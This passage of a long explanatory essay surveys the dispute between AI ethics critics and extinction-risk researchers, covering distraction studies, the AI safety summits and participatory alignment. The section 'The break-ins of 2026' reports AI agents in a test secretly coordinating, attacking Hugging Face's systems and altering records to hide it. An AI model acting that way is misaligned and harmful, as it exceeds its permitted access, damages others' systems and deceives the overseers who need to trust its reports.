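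| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Extinction | Nobody | That the risk be a global priority |

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei ran the kind of company that DAIR held responsible, but they could sign the May statement without accepting blame or any particular duty. This explains why critics who wanted new legal duties for these companies saw the statement as a way to avoid those duties, though it does not make the three signatories insincere.

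### Whether talk of extinction lowers public concern

Critics who call existential risk a distraction may mean that it reduces public concern about present harms, funding for research on them, or lawmakers' efforts to address them. Of these claims, researchers have tested only the first with any care.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online survey experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3.

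They divided the participants into four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about immediate harms such as bias, the third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

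The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running many tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some effects will appear by chance.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
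|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | not reported | not reported | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not reported | not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
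| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the last four rows should be negative, but only one is. Participants in Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

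The exception is the 0.42-point fall in how serious people in Study 2 thought immediate harms would be. It is the largest change in the table and just missed statistical significance after the correction (p = 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). Study 3 did not reproduce it. The published figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely among Americans. But half the people in Study 2 were British, and nobody repeated the test in Britain.

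The claim's wording grew stronger as others repeated it. In the body of the article, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. The university's press release, which SciTechDaily reposted as *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), leaves out the result from Study 2. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, then cited the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

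The design cannot support that conclusion. Participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics are worried about years of news coverage. Because the control group read nothing, some of the effects may come from reading about AI at all. Participants could also rate every danger highly, even though their time for dealing with them is limited. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks or sign a petition, which comes closer to making them choose, but their main article reports only the ratings. The participants were also members of the public, who do not decide what newspapers print or what foundations fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, interprets the study more narrowly, as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, and leaves open the effects on institutions,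 funding and regulators' attention.

Concern also differs from salience, which is how often people put an issue ahead of others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, made this point in October 2026. Many people say they are worried when pollsters ask about AI directly, but only about half a per cent of Americans mention AI or advances in computing when Gallup asks them to name the country's most important problem. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, but any distraction may occur in salience, where AI gets so little attention that one dramatic story could take most of it.

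### Research money and lawmaking

No comparable study exists for research money. To test whether concern about extinction diverts that money, a researcher would need to know what donors would otherwise have funded. Research on biased software loses resources when a company moves engineers from its fairness team to its catastrophe team, but not when an effective altruist moves her donations from bed nets to AI safety.

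The limited evidence on grants gives little support to the idea of an immediate loss of funding. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and DAIR $1.1 million over two. Each grant was larger per year than the foundation's 2021 grant to the same organisation. But Ford had already committed to such work, so its grants are weak evidence about universities, governments or companies, where competition for staff and money may be stronger.

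In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh accepts that stories about extinction can draw attention and funding to important problems, but thinks they do harm when they crowd out other approaches to safety or weaken public trust. She also thinks research that makes today's products safer can help justify long-term spending on existential risk.

The claim about lawmaking is the most serious of the three, since a law can protect millions of people. *Nature*'s editors made this claim in June 2023. *Big bang, low bar* is a paper that answers them. It quotes their complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and notes that the subject of existential risk had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street.

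American policy still addressed present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. That month, the Future of Life Institute joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in calling for three American policies to address both current and future harms. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, appeared together at a conference to demand tighter control of AI. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence, while Bannon has been vocal about lost jobs and child safety.

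These examples show that politicians can address both kinds of danger at once, but not what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, policymakers tend to dismiss existential risk as speculative and turned away from it at an international meeting in Paris in 2025. If talk of extinction had been blocking laws on present harms, those laws should have become easier to pass afterwards. Researchers could check whether they did, as a rough test of the distraction charge.

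Critics also disagree about why AI companies would talk about extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary* lists two of their explanations. The first is that companies want regulators to leave their ordinary products alone. The second is that they want burdensome rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. A company might try both, but the two strategies would involve different lobbying, so records of which bills each company supported or opposed would be better evidence than its executives' speeches.

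### Shared causes and mutual complaints

Two philosophy fellows at the Center for AI Safety, Harding and Kirk-Giannini, agreed with part of the critics' case. In July 2023, they wrote in The Boston Globe that future risks too often "trump" present harms in public debate. They cited a CNN interview in which Hinton was asked why he had not spoken up when Google dismissed Gebru. He replied that her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as machines taking over. Harding and Kirk-Giannini said that people worried about future AI should stop talking this way. They added that even sincere warnings about large-scale risks could amount to free advertising for AI companies unless regulation followed.

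They also argued that people need not choose between addressing present and future harms, because both have the same cause. They said companies profit from AI systems that serve the companies' interests at other people's expense. A company rushing to release a product will not take the time to make it safe or free of bias. Companies build systems that collect personal data because the data is valuable, and they replace workers with chatbots that need no wages, even when the chatbots do the job badly. The same incentives could lead a company to release a far more powerful system before anyone knew how to control it.

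An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), had linked existing AI systems to existential risk in another way. It pointed out that research on existential risk rarely considered AI systems already in use, and suggested ways in which they might make other known threats to humanity worse. The pause letter cited this paper, but its signatories barely used the argument.

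Problems with a common cause may still need different remedies. A law that makes companies pay for the harm their products do would discourage both biased software and reckless experiments. But paying content moderators properly would not make a model easier to control, and testing whether a model can help build a weapon will not free a wrongly arrested man. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a good case for an alliance on regulation, but a funder with money for only one project still has to decide which harm matters more.

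The two groups also distrust each other. *Views on AI aren't binary* collects their complaints, but describes "ethics" and "alignment" as stereotypes that fit few people exactly. Ethics researchers accuse alignment researchers of assigning probabilities to catastrophe without evidence, drawing false comparisons with nuclear weapons and recruiting from a few elite universities. They suspect that wealthy people are drawn to the issue of extinction because it is the one AI disaster that would affect them too. Some say that companies punished them professionally for raising concerns about bias and now spend heavily on alignment.

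Alignment researchers reply that their critics dismiss the danger with insults such as "fearmongering" and "fetish" rather than sound arguments. They say critics who call language models "spicy autocorrect" have not considered that such models might become the basis of autonomous agents. They compare working only on bias to rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Like their critics, they complain of being punished professionally for raising concerns in good faith.

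Many of these complaints are about motives and manners. *Views on AI aren't binary* treats the likelihood of AI escaping human control as one of the root disagreements, because people's estimates of it affect how urgent they think the problem is, how they would divide resources and whether they believe their opponents are sincere. In 2023, both sides had very few relevant cases to draw on when arguing about that likelihood.

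### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face's computer systems during an OpenAI test. According to Infobae's *¿Puede detenerse la inteligencia artificial?* (2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a secret forum and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 joined the attack, and some of them altered records to hide it. Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration* lists similar disclosures from Anthropic, Meta and Google by mid-September.

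On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His post had more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Four days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and warning that within 6 to 12 months a badly aligned AI might be able to take over the internet. Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow down together with other laboratories. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia called predictions of an apocalypse "complete nonsense", and President Trump called fears about rogue AI a hoax.

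Whether "loss of control" is still speculative depends on what the phrase means. In 2023 Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, told *MIT Technology Review* that there was no more evidence of existential risk from AI than there had been in 1950. The same article gave the philosopher Karina Vold's summary of the basic argument for that risk, which is that people may build a machine that outsmarts them, they may be unable to control it, and it may do things they do not want.

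The break-ins are direct evidence that AI systems can act against their operators' wishes, in large numbers and while hiding the traces, so that risk is no longer speculative. The evidence on lasting loss of control is much weaker, since investigators could read the agents' messages and reconstruct what they had done. Human extinction is still a forecast, and The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* says the agents showed no superhuman intelligence.

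Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. That is an informed impression, but there is no way to measure the distance. Her other worry, that later swarms will hide their tracks better and that companies might cover up what they find, is easier to assess. If she is right, the public may never learn of a more serious case. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, drew a similar lesson at a public discussion in September. He compared companies that test their own systems to pupils who mark their own exams, and he wanted governments or outsiders to do the testing. "Stochastic Parrots" is compatible with his proposal, which does not depend on a particular view of superintelligence.

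The incidents also make it harder to separate present harms from future ones. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion by existing software, just as the man whom police wrongly arrested was harmed by existing face recognition. Critics who want to prioritise documented harms now have to include this intrusion, though it did far less damage to ordinary people than biased or abusive uses of AI have.

### How the critics answered

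Gebru did not change her position. In an interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she said that the executives themselves were the danger, that existing law should apply to their companies, and that their requests for special regulation were "a ploy for regulatory capture". *Superintelligenz oder Hype?* (t3n, 2026) reports that she and Bender still regard the warnings about superintelligence as hype. In November, she and the journalist Gil Duran discussed how much electricity and water data centres use. In his introduction to the podcast, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), he asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

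Her point about responsibility is sound. OpenAI built the agents and designed the test, so a court could hold it liable without deciding whether software has intentions. Her point also holds if the danger is real, just as an owner can be liable when an animal escapes.

The claim about motives is harder to defend. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that warnings of extinction are terrible marketing because they encourage politicians to stop companies building data centres just as those companies prepare to sell shares to the public. The charge of regulatory capture also comes from people who, unlike Gebru, want less regulation. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that suit it. Examining Anthropic's motives cannot settle whether he or Gebru is right about regulation.

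Another reply accepts that AI is dangerous and looks at who controls it. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that talk of out-of-control AI distracts people from AI that does exactly what its users want. Its main example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to list people to kill, according to a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. He reported that the army then bombed many of them at home at night, with their families. Aligning the system more closely with its operators' intentions would not have protected those families.

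This is a strong objection to treating alignment as the whole of safety, though researchers who worry about misuse agree with much of it. The article also concedes that the researchers' fears "can't be completely dismissed" and calls for governments to nationalise the AI companies. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in the same left-wing magazine, goes further and tells readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. So the incidents changed some minds among people who share the critics' distrust of the industry.

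Sceptics in the centre changed less. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. The word "rogue" conflates whether agents act of their own volition with whether they do damage, and someone who has to repair a broken network does not need to settle the question of volition.

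Narayanan and Kapoor think most people in the debate have overlooked the possibility that the warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that they make AI less safe. They credit effective altruists with noticing how little governments spend on preventing rare disasters. In 2019 an international report warned of a respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that preparing for one would cost most countries a dollar or two per person a year. Governments have ignored most of what at least 11 expert panels have recommended since 2009. The neglect is even worse in computer security, because specialists there do not usually estimate the risk of a general collapse.

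For this reason Narayanan and Kapoor think Amodei's remark about the internet is worth studying, though somewhat exaggerated, and they complain that security researchers have shown no interest in it. They disagree with him about the remedy. They think AI makes existing weaknesses worse, so they would strengthen hospitals, networks and other institutions instead of relying on alignment to make the models harmless. They also take slow damage seriously, such as news organisations losing readers to chatbots.

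They also offer a new version of the distraction argument. The agents' break-ins, they write, drew "a smattering of headlines" when they became public. Coxon's resignation and his prediction of mass death then drew far more attention. They argue that the extinction story overshadowed a documented failure of the kind safety researchers had been warning about, and so harmed the safety field's own cause. They do not count articles, and the two periods are not directly comparable, because by September reporters had two months of incidents to write about and an insider willing to be quoted.

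It is also unclear whether calmer warnings would work better. Governments mostly ignored the pandemic panels, whose warnings were sober, specific and backed by cost estimates. Coxon's warning had none of these qualities, yet within weeks politicians were calling for hearings and pauses. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this kind of urgency produces good policy, but their own example gives defenders of the extinction warnings a reason to keep trying it.

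## The AI summits and who is invited to define safety

In June 2023, just over a week after the extinction statement, Britain announced that it would hold the first international summit on AI safety. The following month, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked in the journal *Science* on whose terms AI would be made safe.

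### Why technical work might not be enough

Lazar and Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that large AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI.

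A sociotechnical approach studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Suppose a model does exactly what its owner wants, and an insurer uses it to reject claims. Whether anyone is harmed depends on what the insurer gains from a wrongful rejection, whether customers can appeal and whether a regulator checks. Testing the model alone would not reveal any of these factors. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list, says that Lazar and Nelson wanted companies to be accountable and wanted safety work to consider the values of many different groups.

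In November 2023, Lazar co-organised a meeting at Stanford between AI safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report that he called for combining deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. Another speaker, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, pointed out that a social media platform can work against its users' interests even when AI plays little part in it, as on WhatsApp. She added that people disagree about what human interests are, so engineers who "align" a model have to take a side.

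The claim that technical work is inadequate is easier to defend than the claim that only a sociotechnical approach will do. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen lowers a risk even if nothing else changes, but whether the company keeps it switched on will depend on its competitors and the law. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, whose article is on the Data & Society list, argues that a society unable to prevent algorithmic discrimination is ill prepared for larger AI risks. Her argument gives people who care only about catastrophe a reason to support regulation now, although experience with lending software may help little with a model that hides what it is doing.

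At the Stanford meeting, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used technical safety research to argue for wider participation. He and Simon Zhuang had studied an agent who cares about several things but gives a machine a target that covers only some of them. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a machine that keeps maximising this target will eventually make the agent arbitrarily badly off, because it sacrifices whatever the target omits.

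Hadfield-Menell then supposed that the things matter to different people. For example, a website might have 30 moderators, ten for each of three languages, and software that reassigns them to raise a user satisfaction score. If the score counts speakers of only two languages, the software can raise it by moving all ten moderators away from the third. Speakers of that language would then be worse off than before the software was introduced.

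The proof assumes that the interests are independent. If scams in the third language soon spread to the other two, keeping some moderators there helps the software meet its target. Workshop participants therefore questioned how well the formal conditions fit real systems. The theorem is also about machines' targets, so it applies to a summit's guest list only by analogy. Still, it gives safety researchers a reason they already accept for asking whose interests a target leaves out.

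### Who went to Bletchley Park

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees named 27 foreign governments, seven international organisations, 40 companies and other industry participants, and 46 universities, research institutes and civil society groups. The last group included Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, as well as the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. The only African governments on the list were those of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and it included no trade unions.

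The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, defined AI safety broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. Many critics wanted this definition, but the summit would concentrate on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and on two kinds of danger, misuse (for example in biological attacks or cyberattacks) and loss of control.

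According to the UK government's programme, the first day had eight roundtables. Four were about risks, and one of these covered bias, elections, crime and global inequality. The other four were about what companies, national governments, the international community and scientists should do.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises what each group said. The group on loss of control agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but thought there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. It said even a pause in some frontier development might be suitable. The group on society described AI's social risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", and asked governments to include a wide cross-section of citizens, for example on advisory boards. The scientists' group made Lazar and Nelson's main point,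 that AI safety is a sociotechnical challenge that needs social science.

On the second day, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from that session, named leaders of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. China, India and the African governments were not among them. The broadest discussion of risk took place on the first day, but the session on testing the models mainly involved rich countries and the companies that made the models.

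### Objections from outside and inside

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The letter's organisers were the Open Rights Group, Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and the TUC, a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members. The signatories included Amnesty International and the main American union federation. They said the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and described people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled by lenders based on their postcode. They wanted those most exposed to such harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

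The letter's complaint about workers was well founded, since the government had invited dozens of companies and no union. Its complaint that the summit was preoccupied with "remote" existential risks was less accurate, since the roundtable on misuse, for example, concluded that models such as GPT-4 already made some attacks slightly easier. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, called the letter a challenge to "the unacceptable domination of AI policy by narrow interests". The guest list was more mixed than that suggests. AI Now and Mozilla both signed the letter and had places at the summit, although an invitation is weak evidence of influence.

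Twelve civil society participants at the summit made similar criticisms in their own statement, reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing and make companies liable for harm. Nelson, Deborah Raji and the Algorithmic Justice League signed it. So did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, which shows that the demands appealed to people with different priorities. The signatories also warned that their views were those of "a limited few" and could not represent the communities that AI affects, particularly outside the Global North.

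They also wanted governments to ask whether AI was the right tool for a task. A summit on managing frontier models is poorly suited to that question, since the safest choice for a welfare office may be not to buy one. Amnesty International UK said that governments often adopt AI as a technical fix for social problems when their real aim is to cut costs.

US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London on the first day of the summit. Her examples of AI harms included old people denied healthcare by a faulty algorithm and women threatened by abusive partners with fake explicit photographs (RNZ, 2023). She asked rhetorically whether a flood of AI-enabled disinformation was "existential for democracy". In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) quotes her call to address "the full spectrum of AI risk" but is uneasy that even this speech tied policy to "safe AI". A safer algorithm would not,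 for example, compensate a patient already refused treatment.

### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data also organised a small demonstration of public involvement, the People's Panel on AI. Its 11 members were chosen by lottery to broadly reflect the population of England. They spent four days following the AI Fringe, a programme of public events in London around the summit, and discussed what they heard with the help of professional facilitators. They did not attend the closed meetings at Bletchley Park.

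The members' recommendations included an international body to govern AI with citizen involvement, training for people whose work would change, more openness about the use of AI, and further citizens' panels. The proposals were fairly general, which is unsurprising after four days on such a large subject.

On the last day the panel also assessed how well the summit and the Fringe had represented the public's concerns. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) records that members were glad to hear about the creative industries, education, jobs and elections, and glad that the countries at Bletchley had acknowledged the importance of AI safety. Although one of the open letter's organisers had convened the panel, its members did not simply repeat the letter's complaints.

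The panel showed that people without technical training could follow the debate and agree on proposals. But its eleven members cannot show what the English public thinks, let alone what Kenyan data workers think. A panel chosen to reflect a whole population will also include few members of any small group that a particular system harms most. The government had no duty to respond, so the panel had far less authority than the equal seat that critics demand.

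### The government's reasons for a narrow agenda

UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, one of the summit's main planners, cited the small venue and a wish to keep the meeting focused as reasons for the limit.

The UK government and its partners held 24 events before the Bletchley summit to hear from more people. In its summary, the government said that participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks it had chosen, but also raised bias, job losses, deepfakes and disinformation. Some asked for a sociotechnical approach. The government published the programme on 16 October, before two of its four official partner events had taken place, so those two could hardly change the agenda, though they could still inform what delegates said at the summit.

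The government also wanted to avoid duplicating other work. In its introduction to the summit, it said that existing international processes and each country's own institutions were the best places to deal with bias, misinformation and mass automation. It mentioned the Council of Europe, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the G7, and, at home, its own white paper on AI regulation.

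The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, objected that a definition based on extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing AI system from international governance. This was an overstatement, because the Council of Europe was then negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. But leaving other risks to other bodies is fair only if those bodies have comparable power and attention. The British white paper relied on existing regulators and did not at first propose a new law, so telling people harmed by hiring software that another body was responsible did little to help them.

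Rival governments also had to agree, and it is easier to get China and the United States to discuss biological weapons in the hands of terrorists than police surveillance. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, says officials justified the event by comparing it with existing forums such as the G7. China came to the Bletchley summit but does not belong to the G7. In a statement to Parliament, the UK government stressed that the 28 countries that signed the summit's declaration represented a majority of the world's people and economy.

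The declaration only partly supports this argument. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that human rights, fairness, privacy and bias mitigation need to be addressed, and China and Saudi Arabia signed it. Rival states could evidently agree on that wording, although they limited their joint agenda to frontier risks. Even on the narrow subject of testing, the second day's statement did not name China. A limited agenda may have helped bring rivals to the summit, but it did not produce a testing agreement between them.

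### From Seoul to New Delhi

Three more summits followed, and their hosts changed both the theme and the guest list.

| Summit | Host | Participants | Declared themes | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | About 100 people | Frontier AI safety | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU, plans for a scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Governments and a selected group of others | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Voluntary safety promises from 16 companies |
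| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust, governance | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, new fund for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Large public event as well as official meetings | People, planet and progress | Voluntary declaration, with attention to access and development |

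The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* (2024) announced "select" leaders from industry, universities and civil society, so the guest list was still restricted. The main result was that companies promised to publish frameworks defining which risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

On the eve of the Seoul meeting, 25 prominent AI scientists said in an article published in *Science* that governments had done too little since Bletchley. Philip Torr, one of the 25, told the University of Oxford (2024) that it was time to move from vague proposals to concrete commitments. People worried about extreme risks were therefore dissatisfied too, but they objected to the weakness of the measures, whereas the open letter's signatories had objected to the subject and the guest list.

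France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and made work and public-interest AI separate themes, which was much closer to what the unions had asked for. A new foundation, Current AI, began with $400 million for public-interest projects. About 60 countries, including China and India, supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to support it. Britain said it lacked practical detail on global governance and did not address national security enough. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not safety. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", a phrase that had also appeared in the open letter about Bletchley, for nearly opposite reasons.

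The scientific report begun at Bletchley, by contrast, widened in scope. The UK government had given the report, led by Yoshua Bengio, a "narrowly defined scope" of the risks and capabilities of frontier models, and told its writers not to recommend policies. The full report came out shortly before the Paris summit and covered bias, privacy, jobs and environmental damage as well as biological weapons and loss of control. By then, many of the politicians had lost interest in safety, whether defined narrowly or broadly.

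New Delhi was the first of the four summits to be held in the Global South. India called it the AI Impact Summit and set up seven working groups, including one on access to computing power and other resources, one on social inclusion, and one on safe and trusted AI. Governments that had been guests at Bletchley benefited from having a host that treated lack of access as a central problem. A country that cannot afford computing power may reasonably consider lack of access more urgent than the dangers of models it does not build.

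Governments do not always speak for the people in their countries whom AI harms. At the Stanford workshop in 2023, Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued that participation in AI safety had to be global and address the supply chains behind AI, including cheap labour in the Global South. She warned that including more people could leave exploitation unchanged. By that standard, data workers gain little from a summit in New Delhi unless it affects their contracts, and voluntary declarations do not bind their employers.

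Png and the workshop's participants also discussed the difficulty of deciding whom to invite. Consulting only current users of a technology would leave out communities that will feel its effects before they have access to it. It is often unclear who can represent people with little political power, and a long search for the right representatives can delay justice for those already harmed. Inviting more people also doesn't guarantee stronger commitments, since the Paris summit's statement was no more binding than Bletchley's even though Paris invited about ten times as many people.

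### New names and narrower remits

In 2023 Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government said the institute would study risks ranging from "social harms like bias and disinformation" to biological and cyber security. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would work on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and a new criminal misuse team would work on fraud and child sexual abuse.

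The new remit still covered some present harms, including fraud and child abuse. Governments can treat these as crime, whereas discrimination often comes from employers and public bodies acting within their ordinary powers. Research on catastrophic risk also continued after the change of name. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI under control. British equality and data protection law still applied to biased systems, but the public body with the best access to leading models would no longer make discrimination a priority.

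American policy changed more sharply. According to Data & Society, an official advisory committee recommended in 2024 that the US AI Safety Institute treat safety as "an expansive field" that included broader social concerns. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and ended federal programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion. In March *Wired* reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

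Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* followed in July. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and treated diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to accuracy. In 2024 Google's image generator had changed the race of historical figures such as popes and Vikings, a real example of the inaccuracy the order objected to. But an official has to decide what counts as neutral, and a supplier who wants government contracts may drop legitimate tests for discrimination to avoid a dispute. The order also had the government decide how a model should behave, a question that other projects were putting to the public.

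These measures hurt ethics work more than safety work. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, called for removing diversity, misinformation and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk, but it recommended research on how to interpret and control AI systems, and tests for cyber and biological dangers. The National Science Foundation had also cancelled many grants on diversity and misinformation that spring. Researchers on catastrophic risk lost the "safety" label and some political support, while researchers on discrimination lost their subject's place in official guidance and, in some cases, their funding.

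This comparison overstates how secure catastrophe-focused researchers were, because a government that could remove bias from an institute's remit could later remove loss of control. The damage to the critics' cause was more immediate. In 2023 the British government told them that other institutions would deal with discrimination and that its own institute would also study it. Within 16 months the government withdrew the second assurance, and the people affected by discrimination had no vote in either decision.

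## Experiments in asking communities how AI models should behave

Several AI companies and universities have asked members of the public how a language model should behave. This work is called participatory alignment. Alignment means trying to make an AI system follow the values people intend for it. Participatory alignment can bring affected communities closer to technical safety research than government summits on AI do, because researchers can use the public's answers to train a model. In three of the best-known projects, though, the researchers and companies still made most of the decisions.

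### How human judgments enter a model

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on people's judgments. In the standard method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any new reply a single score. Developers then adjust the language model until its replies score well.

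Raters don't usually decide what makes one reply "better" than another. According to *Desired behaviors*, developers have broadly agreed that a reply should be helpful, honest and harmless. The Anthropic researchers who proposed these criteria called them "simple and memorable" and said the three seemed to cover most of what they wanted.

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. A model compares two replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as being the least threatening or aggressive. The people who write the list therefore make the most important human judgments.

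Either way, the developer has to combine many opinions into one, and a minority's opinion can disappear. Suppose 1,000 people rate a reply, and 100 of them belong to a group that the reply describes. If 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900 find the reply harmful, only 17 per cent of all raters object. A majority vote would therefore label the reply harmless, even though most raters from the group it describes find it harmful.

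Hiring more raters from the group would do little unless the developer also changed the rule for combining answers. If the group supplied 200 of the 1,000 raters, objections would rise only to 24 per cent, and the vote would change only once the group made up about 57 per cent of the pool. A different rule could label a reply harmful whenever most of an affected group objected. That rule would need enough raters from each group, because with only ten, chance alone could move the share objecting by about 25 percentage points either way.

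Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that developers commonly make the problem worse by throwing out examples on which raters disagree, treating the disagreement as noise, and by reporting average scores, which hide the complaints of a minority.

### Focus groups at Google DeepMind

Researchers at Google DeepMind asked people from historically marginalised groups what rules they would want AI models to follow. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes eight online focus groups held with 44 Americans between December 2022 and March 2023. There were two sessions each for women, Latino participants, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Each person received $150 for about two hours.

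The researchers first asked specialists in hate speech for common insults and stereotypes about each group. They used these to make one chatbot provoke another, then picked six to ten exchanges per session that were neither plainly harmless nor grossly offensive. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed them with a moderator and rated them again.

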